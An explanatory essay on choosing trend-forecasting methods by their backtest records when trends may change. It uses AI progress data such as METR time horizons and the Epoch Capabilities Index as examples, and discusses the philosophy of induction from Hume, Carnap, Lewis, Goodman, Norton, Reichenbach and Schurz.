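# Choosing forecasting methods by past accuracy when trends can change

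## Trend forecasts and how they are tested on the past

Trend forecasting extends a pattern in past data into the future. A forecaster fits a curve to a series of observations, such as yearly sales or the computing power used to train AI systems, and reads off later values. Several curves often fit the existing data about equally well but give different forecasts, so the forecaster needs a way to choose between them. A common way is to use the method that would have predicted the past best. This seems sensible as long as the future resembles the past, but it is much less clear how useful it is when the trend itself may change.

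A current dispute over forecasting AI progress shows the difficulty. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes their "time horizons". A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits an exponential curve to this data, which means growth by a constant factor each year. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit a sigmoid to the same data. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point and then levels off.

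Suppose a forecaster tests an exponential and a sigmoid at many past dates and finds that the exponential nearly always came closer to what happened next. If those dates fall well before the sigmoid's inflection point, the record is little evidence about whether growth will slow, because the two curves are almost the same there. The record may even be unfair to the sigmoid. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that when only the left side of the S is there to fit, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. Sigmoids fitted to early data would therefore have given erratic forecasts and scored poorly, even if growth does level off in the end.

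### Log-linear trends

If a series starts at y(0) and grows by a factor g each year, its value after t years is y(t) = y(0) × g^t. Taking logarithms gives ln y(t) = ln y(0) + t × ln g, which is a straight line in t. Hence the name log-linear trend. The line has two parameters, a level and a slope, and a structural break is a date at which either of them changes. (Statisticians have formal tests for finding such dates.)

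People often state the slope as a doubling time. Solving g^t = 2 gives t = ln 2 / ln g years, or 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. A series that triples every year has g = 3, so its doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months.

### How a backtest works

In a backtest, the forecaster picks a past date, called the forecast origin, and sets aside all later data. She fits the method to the earlier data and forecasts a fixed distance ahead, called the horizon. This horizon is unrelated to METR's time horizon. In *tsCV*, a manual page for forecasting software, Hyndman writes the error as e(t+h) = y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h|t), the observed value h steps after the origin t minus the forecast made at t. The forecaster then moves the origin forward, refits the method, forecasts again, and averages the errors over all the origins.

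A method should be tested at the forecast horizon that matters for the decision. SAS (2016), the software company, gives the example of a firm that cannot affect supply or demand over the next two weeks. That firm should judge methods by their accuracy three weeks ahead, not one week ahead.

A small invented series shows the arithmetic. Count its growth in doublings since the start, so that the numbers are already on a log scale, and let the values in years 0 to 5 be 0, 1.2, 2.0, 3.0, 4.2 and 5.0. The long-run method adds the average yearly growth since year 0 to the latest value. The last-step method adds only the latest year's growth. With a horizon of one year and three origins, the backtest looks like this:

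| Origin | Observed a year later | Long-run forecast (error) | Last-step forecast (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 (0) | 2.8 (0.2) |
| Year 3 | 4.2 | 4.0 (0.2) | 4.0 (0.2) |
| Year 4 | 5.0 | 5.25 (−0.25) | 5.4 (−0.4) |

The usual score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring keeps misses in opposite directions from canceling, and it makes a miss of 0.4 count as much as four misses of 0.2. The RMSE is 0.18 doublings for the long-run method and 0.28 for the last-step method, which correspond to misses by factors of about 1.14 and 1.22. Based on this record, the forecaster would choose the long-run method.

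The long-run method trains on an expanding window, which always begins at year 0 and grows as the origin moves forward. The last-step method trains on a rolling window of fixed length (here two observations), which drops the oldest observation whenever a new one arrives. After a change in trend, a rolling window soon drops the outdated data. When the trend has not changed, it drops useful data, which makes its forecasts more sensitive to noise.

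"Rolling origin" means only that the origin moves, whichever window the forecaster uses. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, contrasts this with a test from a single fixed origin, where an outlier or a jump in level can make the poorer model look better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested a forecast of AI capabilities from one origin, September 2024, and said they had picked that date because it was especially unfavourable. That is a reasonable stress test but poor evidence of how the method does on an ordinary date.

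*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares eight curves using expanding windows. Each curve's window started with at least four or five data points and grew by one observation at a time. Epoch AI scored the forecasts on the next observation alone and on all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the origin. It chose six months as the main measure beforehand, which matters because an analyst who looks at the results first has five chances to find a horizon at which a favourite curve scores well.

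Another weakness of backtests on short series is that their test periods overlap. If the origin moves by one model release and each test period lasts six months, a single surprising release counts against the forecasts from several origins, so the score seems to rest on more evidence than it does. Overlap is easy to avoid when data are plentiful. The software guide *Expanding window approach* starts with ten years of monthly data and moves the origin far enough each time that its 18-month test periods never overlap. AI series with a few dozen releases over a few years can fit only a few test periods without overlap.

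Choosing the curve that best fits past data favors flexible curves, because goodness of fit measures how close a curve lies to the same data that set its parameters. A quadratic curve includes the straight line as a special case, so its least-squares fit is never worse than the line's, even when the extra bend follows only noise. A backtest compares the curve with data from after the forecast origin, and the noise in those data cannot have influenced the fit.

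In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) questions the use of backtests to compare models. He had helped devise a test of whether one set of forecasts is more accurate than another, and he complained that much of the later literature used it to compare models instead. He considers methods that use the full sample simpler and more compelling for that purpose. Such methods can correct for flexibility by penalizing each extra parameter. His complaint is persuasive for short series, where the earliest fits in a backtest rely on only a few points. It is less persuasive when the aim is to learn how well a procedure forecasts, which is the use Diebold endorses.

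### Errors on a log scale and on the raw scale

The invented series was in doublings, so its errors measured the ratio between the forecast and the true value. Scoring the same forecasts in the original units can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true values at two dates are 10 and 1,000. Method A forecasts 20 and 1,100, and method B forecasts 11 and 1,300. In the original units, the RMSE is about 71 for A and 212 for B, because it depends almost entirely on the errors at the second date, when the true value is larger. In doublings, it is about 0.71 for A and 0.28 for B, because A's first forecast was wrong by a factor of 2, while B's largest error was a factor of 1.3.

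The raw scale also treats high and low forecasts differently. If the true value is 100, forecasts of 200 and 50 are both wrong by a factor of two, but their raw errors are 100 and 50. Raw scores on a fast-growing series therefore tend to favour methods that err low. The right scale depends on how the forecast will be used. For someone buying electricity for data centres, the cost of a shortfall depends on its absolute size, while someone estimating a growth rate cares about ratios. In its backtest, Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting or scoring anything.

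### Four series about AI

Forecasts of AI progress rely on a few data series, all of which involve more estimation than their plots show. Analysts often reduce each one to a frontier series, which keeps only the models that set a record when released.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). When a developer does not publish the number, outsiders estimate it from the chips and the running time, or from the model's size. For a standard language model, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

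Training tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that a model processes in training. The developer can count them exactly, while everyone else depends on disclosure or guesswork. Developers split text into tokens in different ways and may train on the same text more than once, so equal token counts can represent different amounts of text. When compute is estimated from the token count, any error in the count carries over to the compute estimate.

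The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or compute, and fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

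The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so a 10% rise in the index has no meaning, and forecasters fit straight lines to the index rather than to its logarithm. A straight line in the ECI still corresponds roughly to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, found that their capability scores track the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect linear relation).

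Because the scores are estimated jointly, new benchmark results can shift the scores of old models. A change of method can also shift them, and *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian model in November 2026. A backtest that cuts off today's scores at a 2024 forecast origin therefore uses numbers that nobody had in 2024. A strict backtest would need the table of scores as it stood then.

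The METR time horizon comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the system's chance of success against human time and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR observes the successes and failures directly, along with most of the human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines a version with 228 tasks, and for 29% of them an expert estimated the human time.

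The horizon is an estimate and can be imprecise. METR (2026) estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Equal steps on its log scale also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were of nearly the same difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the set of tasks changed too, with METR's November 2026 update adding much longer and more open-ended ones.

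### Stable trends and stable rankings

Someone who picks a forecasting method by its record needs the ranking of methods to be stable, meaning that the method that was most accurate in the past is also the most accurate in the forecast period. The ranking can be stable even if the trend is not, that is, even if the trend's parameters change over the past data and the forecast period.

Sometimes both fail together. If the invented series speeds up to two doublings a year after year 5, it reaches 7, 9 and 11 in the next three years. Over those years, the long-run method has an RMSE of 0.86 doublings and the last-step method has an RMSE of 0.69, which reverses their earlier ranking.

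A trend can change without changing which forecasting method is more accurate. If a series that has doubled every year slows to 70% annual growth, a log-linear forecast made just before the slowdown will be too high by a factor of 1.18 after one year. A forecast of no change, which was also less accurate before the slowdown, will be too low by a factor of 1.7. Measured on a log scale, the no-change forecast would be closer only if growth fell below about 41% a year. Choosing by past accuracy would therefore have selected the better method here, but the past errors would not have shown that its next forecast would be 18% too high.

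The ranking can also change when the trend does not. Suppose a series doubles every year, and each observation carries an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings. A rule-of-thumb method always adds 0.9 doublings to the latest value, and this constant error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to its expected squared error every year. The long-run method estimates the growth rate from the noisy data, which adds 0.06 to its expected squared error with three observations but only 0.004 with 21. The rule of thumb therefore has the lower expected squared error at first, but the long-run method has the lower one from the tenth observation on. A forecaster who chose the rule of thumb for its early record could expect to do worse than the long-run method from that point, for as long as the trend continued unchanged.

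## Is past accuracy a reason to expect future accuracy?

A forecaster who picks the method with the best record relies on an argument that she rarely writes down:

1. Method M has been more accurate than its rivals.
2. Conditions in the forecast period will resemble past conditions in the relevant respects.
3. Therefore, M will be more accurate than its rivals in the forecast period.

A backtest is evidence of how accurate M has been. That evidence may be weak, for instance because the test periods overlap, but more data and better scoring would strengthen it. They would do little to support the claim that conditions will resemble the past (the resemblance premise), because no backtest contains observations from the forecast period. Without this premise, it does not follow from M's record that M will be accurate in the future.

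The "relevant respects" are the conditions that made M more accurate, and these have to persist. The future always differs from the past in some ways, but most of them are harmless. In the invented series from the previous section, yearly growth varied around a steady average, so the method that averaged growth over all the years beat the method that copied the latest year's growth. Once growth jumped, the old average was a poor guide.

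So a forecaster who knows why M did well knows to check whether those reasons still apply. If she knows only that M did well, she needs some general reason to believe the resemblance premise.

### Hume's circle

An obvious reason to expect past accuracy to continue is that the future has usually resembled the past. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that this reasoning is circular. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma for anyone trying to show that the future will resemble the past. An argument that doesn't use observations can establish only what could not have been otherwise, and the resemblance could fail, since "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". An argument that does use observations moves from cases we have seen to cases we have not, so it already assumes that the two are alike.

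Both halves of the dilemma apply to trends. No theorem guarantees that a series that has doubled for twenty years will keep doubling in the twenty-first. If the forecaster replies that this trend has survived every earlier prediction of its end, she is listing past cases, and she needs the resemblance premise again to infer the next one. The same is true of methods. "M has won every backtest so far, in good years and bad" describes a longer record of past cases, and inferring that M will win again requires the same premise.

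M's record may be too good to be luck. Howson, in *Hume's Problem*, describes the same argument about physics, whose theories predict some quantities to so many decimal places that it is hard to believe false theories would do so by chance. If M and a rival were equally good and their contests were independent, M would win ten in a row with a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is a strong reason to think that its record was not luck. But M may have won because it suited the conditions of those ten years. That would explain its record, and M could still do badly when conditions change.

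Hume's argument covers every inference from experience, including his own example of expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us, so it can seem irrelevant to forecasters. The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought the general question of whether induction as a whole is rational was confused. On his view, it is like asking whether the law of the land is legal, because fitting our beliefs to the strength of the evidence is what we mean by being rational about matters of fact.

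Even if Strawson is right, the forecaster still has a problem, because Strawson allowed that we can ask whether a particular inference is supported by enough evidence. He also distinguished the rationality of induction from its success, which depends on what the world is like, so a perfectly rational forecaster can still lose a great deal of money.

### Can a good record support itself?

The American philosopher Max Black agreed that the case for induction is itself inductive, but he did not think this made it worthless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes his 1958 rule that if most of the A's examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B, we should conclude that the next A will probably be B. Black applied the rule to itself, arguing that most uses of it have succeeded in a wide variety of conditions, so the next use will probably succeed too.

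An argument can be circular in two ways. It can include its conclusion among its premises, which makes it useless, or it can use a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable, which philosophers call rule-circularity. Black's argument is circular only in the second, weaker sense. Its defenders add that deduction has the same problem. Anyone who tries to justify the step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q" will have to use that step in the justification.

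But bad rules can pass the same test. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) repeats a 1957 example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Counter-induction is the rule of predicting the opposite of what the past suggests. It has mostly failed in the past, so by counter-induction it will succeed in the future.

Forecasters could also follow a counter-inductive rule and always use the method with the worst record. In the invented series, the long-run method was more accurate in the first comparison, the forecast for year 3. A forecaster who used the method with the better record from then on would have missed by 0.2 doublings in year 4 and 0.25 in year 5. One who used the method with the worse record would have missed by 0.2 and 0.4. The first forecaster can cite her record as a reason to continue, but so can the second, because he counts a poor record as a reason to keep using a rule.

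Brian Skyrms's textbook *Choice and Chance* discusses a version of the inductive defence in which no rule supports itself. It sorts inductive arguments into levels. Level-1 arguments are about events, level-2 arguments are about how well level-1 arguments have worked, and so on. Each level supports the one below. Forecasters already use something like the first few levels. They extrapolate a series, use backtests to choose between ways of extrapolating it, and sometimes compare the records of different kinds of backtest.

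However, Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that induction about methods needs a justification just as induction about events did, so every level needs another above it, in an infinite regress. Some people might accept the regress, but a more serious problem is that a counter-inductivist can build the same structure. On level 2 he notes that his level-1 arguments have mostly failed and concludes that the next one will succeed, and he can do the same on every level. So if a system of rules needs only support from higher levels, a crazy system can be as well supported as a sensible one.

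David Papineau, who defends the inductive justification, concedes most of this. Henderson quotes his remark that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". The argument will not persuade a sceptic, but it is a useful consistency check. If choosing the method with the best record had usually led to worse forecasts than choosing at random, someone who trusted past records would have a reason to stop.

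The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a bolder reply, that we may rely on a way of reasoning, such as induction, unless we have specific reasons to doubt it. We have plenty of such reasons to doubt counter-induction, which keeps leading to false conclusions. A sceptic will object that this argument relies on counter-induction's past record. Still, this approach seems a sensible default for everyday life, since we have to start from the practices we have.

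It is less useful to someone who is worried about a change in trend, because she usually does have a specific reason for doubt. Perhaps a supplier is close to capacity, or a new law takes effect next year. The presumption of innocence then lapses just when she needs it. (Hans Reichenbach and later Schurz tried a different defence, that following the record is the best available policy whether or not it succeeds.)

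### How much should a good record count?

Suppose the forecaster sets Hume aside and grants that a record counts for something. She still has to decide how much. Rudolf Carnap, who spent much of his career trying to build a logic of induction, offered a whole family of answers in 1952, known as the continuum of inductive methods. Suppose there are k kinds of outcome, and n_i of the n observations so far were of kind i. The probability that the next observation will be of kind i is then

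(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where λ is a number, zero or greater, that the user chooses. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis explains the formula in terms of imaginary data. Add λ fictitious observations to the real ones, divided equally among the k kinds, and take the share of kind i in the enlarged sample. With few real observations, the fictitious ones dominate, and the probability stays near 1/k. As real observations accumulate, the probability moves towards the observed share. Lewis describes λ as a measure of caution in learning from experience.

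Suppose a trend held in 9 of the past 10 years. There are two possible outcomes, holding and failing, so k = 2. With λ = 2, the probability that the trend will hold next year is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. With λ = 20, it is (9 + 10)/(10 + 20), or 0.63. Two people who use different values of λ can therefore agree on every observation and still disagree on whether to rely on the trend.

| λ | Held in 9 of 10 years | Held in 90 of 100 years |
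|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More data shrink the disagreement, unless someone has chosen an infinite λ, which means ignoring the data. But a forecaster with ten yearly observations cannot wait ninety years to collect a hundred.

The case of k = 2 and λ = 2 is the rule of succession, which predates Carnap. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in 1814 to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he got 1,826,214 to 1. The logician John Venn found it "hard to take such a rule as this seriously". After a single observation, the rule gives odds of 2 to 1 that the next case will be the same. Venn took up an example in which someone sees a shark with a pilot fish for the first time, and asked whether that person should bet 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. He also asked what would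 count as the same thing happening again, such as whether the fish must swim in front, at the same distance and in the same ocean.

His question is a good one to ask about trends. Carnap's formula takes as given the number of years in which a trend held, but that number depends on how far we let growth stray before we say the trend has failed. Over the same 10 years, a trend might hold in 9 with a tolerance of 10% but in only 6 with a tolerance of 5%.

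### Why the order of observations matters

A more serious problem for anyone who suspects a change in trend is that the formula uses only totals. Suppose one trend failed in its first year and then held for nine, while another held for nine years and failed in the most recent one. With λ = 2, the formula gives both a probability of 0.83. Most forecasters would worry much more about the trend that has just failed.

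This indifference to order is called exchangeability. A person's probabilities are exchangeable if she considers a record equally likely whatever the order of its observations. Henderson suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to make Hume's idea of a uniform nature precise. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone's probabilities for an infinite sequence are exchangeable, they are the same as if she took the observations to be independent draws with fixed but unknown chances. A structural break is a change in those chances, so someone who uses Carnap's formula has in effect ruled out a break before looking at the data.

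Markov exchangeability is a weaker assumption, under which the probability of a record depends only on its starting point and on how often each kind of outcome follows itself or another kind. Suppose a trend held for five years and then failed for five. Carnap's formula with λ = 2, applied to all ten years, gives a probability of 0.5 that the trend will hold next year. If the formula is applied only to years that came right after a failure, the probability falls to (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.17, because the trend failed in all four of those years. If the trend had instead alternated between holding and failing for ten years, ending with a failure, the same calculation would give 0.83.

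This is clearly an improvement, but it still assumes uniformity, because it treats the chances of moving from one outcome to another as fixed. A break can change those chances too.

### Methods that recommend themselves

Nobody knows which value of λ is most accurate, so anyone who wants to choose that value has to estimate it, and this takes an inductive method. Lewis compares the situation to one in which every consumer magazine publishes a ranking of consumer magazines. A reader looking for the best magazine would first have to decide whose ranking to trust.

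Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Immodesty is not enough to make a method trustworthy, which he illustrates with a borrowed story about a crystal-gazer who checked whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she saw the answer "Yes". But Lewis thinks immodesty is necessary, because if you trust a method and by its estimate another is more accurate, you should switch to the other.

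Suppose a forecaster's policy is to follow whichever procedure has the best backtest, and she always picks the single method with the lowest past error. If backtests show that averaging all the methods would have done better, her policy gives her a reason to average them instead of picking one.

Lewis hoped that immodesty would settle the choice of λ. He measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimating how common each kind of outcome is, and he proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest for any sample. If a trend held in 9 of 10 years, and we treat those years as a sample from a very long run, his equation gives λ = 2/3. The probability that the trend will hold next year is then 0.875, which looks reasonable.

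If the trend held in all ten years, the immodest value is λ = 0, which gives a probability of 1 that the trend will hold next year. The same is true after a single year in which the trend held. Lewis recognised that this was absurd and wondered whether the measure of accuracy was to blame. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), he remarked that "nobody in his right mind" would trust the method with λ = 0.

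Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that the result rested on a mistake, because Lewis's measure of accuracy included situations that the evidence had already ruled out. Spielman proved that, once we leave these out, every admissible value of λ is immodest. We should expect something like this because, if you measure errors by their squares, the estimate with the smallest expected error is the average of the possible values, weighted by your probabilities. So if you calculate expected errors with your own probabilities, your own estimate will come out best.

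Spielman concluded that Lewis's test was of no value for choosing λ. That seems right, and forecasters can learn from it. When a statistician fits a straight line to the logarithm of a series, her software can usually calculate a range that should contain 95% of future observations if the same line continues. A narrow range means that the forecast will be precise if the trend is stable, but it isn't evidence that the trend is stable.

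### Two trends with the same backtest

Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1955 that before we can decide how much to trust a pattern, we have to say which pattern we mean. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green when observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is green, and so is also grue. If past cases support the claim that all emeralds are green, they seem to support equally the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that emeralds first observed after that date will be blue.

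A grue-like trend is easy to make. Suppose a series has doubled every year. One hypothesis is that it is log-linear throughout, and another is that it is log-linear until next year and then flat. Both fit every past observation equally well and give the same forecast from every past origin for every date up to next year, so their backtests are identical at every horizon, for any number of origins and any error measure. But for five years from now, the first hypothesis predicts a value 32 times today's, while the second predicts a value only twice today's.

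Probability theory does not settle the choice between them either. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. These two predicted the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities still comes entirely from her prior. If she initially thought continued growth was nine times as likely as the flat future, she will still think so after fifty years of doubling. Schurz adds that relying on priors brings back Hume's circle, because we can judge how well a prior will do in the future only by assuming some prior.

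One might object that the flat hypothesis is the odd one because it mentions a date. The philosopher John Foster argued similarly that a law restricted to a particular period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times. Goodman answered complaints about dates by arguing that whether a hypothesis mentions one depends on our vocabulary. For each year up to next year, let "schmowth" be the number of doublings in that year, and for each year after that, let it be the number of doublings plus one. The series that goes flat then has a constant schmowth of one, while the schmowth of the series that keeps doubling rises from one to two. Someone brought up to speak of schmowth would therefore see continued doubling as the hypothesis with a break in it.

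Forecasters must often choose between expecting a series to keep growing by the same percentage and expecting it to keep growing by the same amount. Constant percentage growth adds a larger amount each period, while growth by a constant amount is a smaller percentage each period. Whether a forecast contains a change therefore depends on which of these quantities we expect to stay the same.

Foster's argument is also weaker for trends than for laws of nature. It would be strange if gravity stopped working next year, but not if sales of a product stopped growing. A firm that knows its factory will be at full capacity by then should expect its sales growth to slow or stop.

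Goodman's solution was to favour terms that are better entrenched. A term is more entrenched the more people have used it in generalisations that they adopted and extended to new cases. We should therefore extend "green", which has a long history of such use, rather than "grue", which has none. Similarly, people have extended exponential growth to new cases many times, but they have not regularly extended growth that stops next year.

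The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to entrenchment. Paul Teller called it "a crude measure". Two terms can apply to exactly the same things but have different histories of use, and it is unclear how to score them. Teller also thought the proposal was far too conservative. New scientific terms have no history of use, so science could never confirm anything new if we could confirm only hypotheses in well-entrenched terms.

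Entrenchment gives fairly good reason to reject a trend that is "log-linear until next year, then flat", but that trend was implausible anyway. It gives much less reason to choose between an exponential and a sigmoid, because economists have often projected exponential growth and biologists have often projected S-shaped growth. Early data also do little to distinguish the two curves, as the dispute over METR's time horizons showed.

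### Local facts about the domain

Some perfect records are plainly no guide to the future. Henderson mentions a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. Nobody concludes from this that she will be under 40 on her next birthday, whatever her age, because we know that people turn a year older on each birthday. We can reject that inference without a theory of entrenchment or a value of λ.

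In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that there are no universal rules of inductive inference. He thinks every induction is justified by facts about a particular domain, and only within that domain. In his well-known example, we can infer the melting point of a chemical element from a few samples, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. An inference of the same form fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

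Suppose the share of households that own a new device is 1% in the first year, then 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. A log-linear trend has a perfect record on these figures, but its forecast for two years later is 128%. A rule based only on past accuracy cannot detect the problem, which is obvious to anyone who knows that a share cannot exceed 100%.

Facts about the domain can help a forecaster judge when a trend will slow, as well as rule out impossible forecasts. Suppose the share of households with a device doubled each year because each owner persuaded one new household a year to buy it. A forecaster who knows this can expect the doubling to continue while most households lack the device. She can also expect growth to slow well before the share reaches 100%, since owners will increasingly be talking to other owners. She can replace the vague claim that the future will resemble the past with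 two specific claims that she could check with a survey: owners are still persuading their neighbours, and plenty of neighbours still lack the device. For AI trends, the facts to check would include physical and economic limits on chips, electricity and money.

This fits Norton's claim that we can control the risk in an induction by investigating the facts behind it. It also explains why a short record is sometimes enough and a long one sometimes is not. Ten years of steady growth are good evidence of future growth if the causes are still in place, but not if they are about to run out.

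One objection is that the forecaster has to learn these facts somehow. Her belief that owners persuade their neighbours comes from past surveys, and to rely on those surveys she needs further facts about how people answer questions. Each induction rests on a fact that must itself be learned by induction, so the result is a regress instead of Hume's circle. Henderson reports that Elliott Sober thinks a regress still leads to scepticism, while Samir Okasha suggests that perhaps "infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all".

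Norton first replies that if his theory fails to stop the regress, it is no worse than its rivals, since they all face Hume's problem. That is fair, but it does not answer Hume. His second, more ambitious reply is that the problem arises only because we look for universal rules. If we justify a rule by its past success, we need another rule to get from that success to the future, and so on without end. Norton thinks there are no such rules to justify. On his view, inductions rest on facts, and the facts of a mature science support one another in a dense network, so no first fact has to support all the others. Critics such as Peter Achinstein and John Worrall doubt that he can do without general rules.

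The forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because in practice her regress usually ends after a few steps at something that neither she nor her critics seriously doubt. For example, if she is unsure whether sales will keep growing, she can still find out whether the factory is at capacity.

Norton's theory is less useful when nobody knows why a trend has held. The forecaster then does not know which facts to investigate, and she may not recognise the important change when it comes. She can still look for the causes, but she may have to make a forecast before she finds them, with little evidence except each method's past accuracy.

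## Following whichever method has done best so far

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed. In the 1930s he argued that it is still the best bet, because if any method of prediction works, induction will. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, quotes his comparison with a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could, so it makes sense to operate.

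Reichenbach had a narrow idea of what it means for a method to work. If we recorded each year whether a trend held, and the record went on forever, the share of years in which it held might settle down to a fixed value. Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find that value. His rule was to estimate it by the share observed so far, which is Carnap's formula with λ = 0. If the share settles down, these estimates will eventually come close to the right value. If it never does, no method can succeed, because there is no value to find.

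A series can be predictable even if the share of years in which a trend holds never settles down. Suppose a trend holds for one year, fails for two, holds for four, fails for eight, and so on. The share swings forever between about one third and two thirds, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict every year correctly. Sterkenburg considers this kind of case the most destructive objection to Reichenbach's argument.

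Reichenbach's argument also applies only to the long run. Many other rules reach the right value eventually. One is "estimate 99% for the first thousand years, then use the observed share", and the argument supports it equally well. But a forecaster with ten years of data needs to know what to expect in year eleven. *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* (Pitts, 2023) repeats the old question of why we should trust science now if it will start to outperform fortune-telling only in a million years.

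### Induction about methods

Reichenbach had a reply to the first problem. If a clairvoyant kept correctly predicting a series that ordinary induction could not predict, an inductivist could notice her success and infer that it would continue. Reichenbach never made this idea precise, but Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, has done so by separating two kinds of induction. Object-induction extends patterns in events, such as sales or sunrises, while meta-induction extends patterns in the success of methods. Someone who uses meta-induction will rely on the clairvoyant if her record is good enough.

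Schurz defends induction in two stages. He first proves that a certain kind of meta-induction does about as well as the best available method, whatever happens. He then observes that object-induction has so far done better than alternatives such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction currently favours it. He doesn't assume at either stage that the future will resemble the past, so his argument would avoid Hume's circle if it worked.

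The proof concerns a repeated game. In each round, every method in a pool makes a forecast, the meta-inductivist makes hers, and then the outcome is revealed. Each forecast receives a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). The meta-inductivist's regret is her total loss minus that of the best method in the pool. The pool can contain only accessible methods. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024), a method is accessible if she can see its forecasts and its record, even if she doesn't understand how it works.

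### Imitating the best method

The simplest kind of meta-induction is to copy whichever method has the lowest total loss so far. Schurz calls this imitate-the-best, and a forecaster does it when she uses the method that won a backtest. It works well if the lead rarely changes, but it can fail badly if the lead changes often.

Suppose a firm's growth is above average in odd years and below average in even years. An optimist always forecasts above-average growth, and a pessimist always forecasts below-average growth. A forecaster copies whichever of them has made fewer mistakes, and copies the pessimist when they are tied. In year 1 she copies the pessimist and is wrong. The optimist is now ahead, so she copies him in year 2 and is wrong again. The two are then tied, and the cycle repeats. After ten years she has made ten mistakes, while the optimist and the pessimist have made five each.

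An ordinary two-year cycle is enough to cause this, without a malicious opponent. A cleverer rule for choosing whom to copy would not solve the problem in general. If the forecaster must say either 0 or 1, then any rule she follows will be wrong every time on some series. On that series, either the optimist or the pessimist is right at least half the time.

### Averaging instead of choosing

The solution is to allow forecasts between 0 and 1 and to average the methods instead of picking one. In exponentially weighted averaging, every method starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the forecaster updates it:

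new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

Her next forecast is the average of the methods' forecasts, weighted by these numbers. The learning rate η determines how quickly a method loses influence when it does badly. With η = 0.74, which is the best choice for two methods and ten rounds, a loss of 1 cuts a method's weight by slightly more than half. On the two-year cycle, the two approaches give these forecasts:

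| Year | Imitate-the-best | Weighted average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |

If the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the weighted average loses a total of 5.9 over ten years. That is a little worse than the optimist and the pessimist, who each lose 5, but much better than imitate-the-best, which loses 10.

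To guarantee that this approach will work on any series, we need the loss to be bounded and convex. Bounded means that one terrible round cannot add an unlimited amount to the total loss. Convex means that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the individual forecasts' losses, which is true of both absolute and squared errors.

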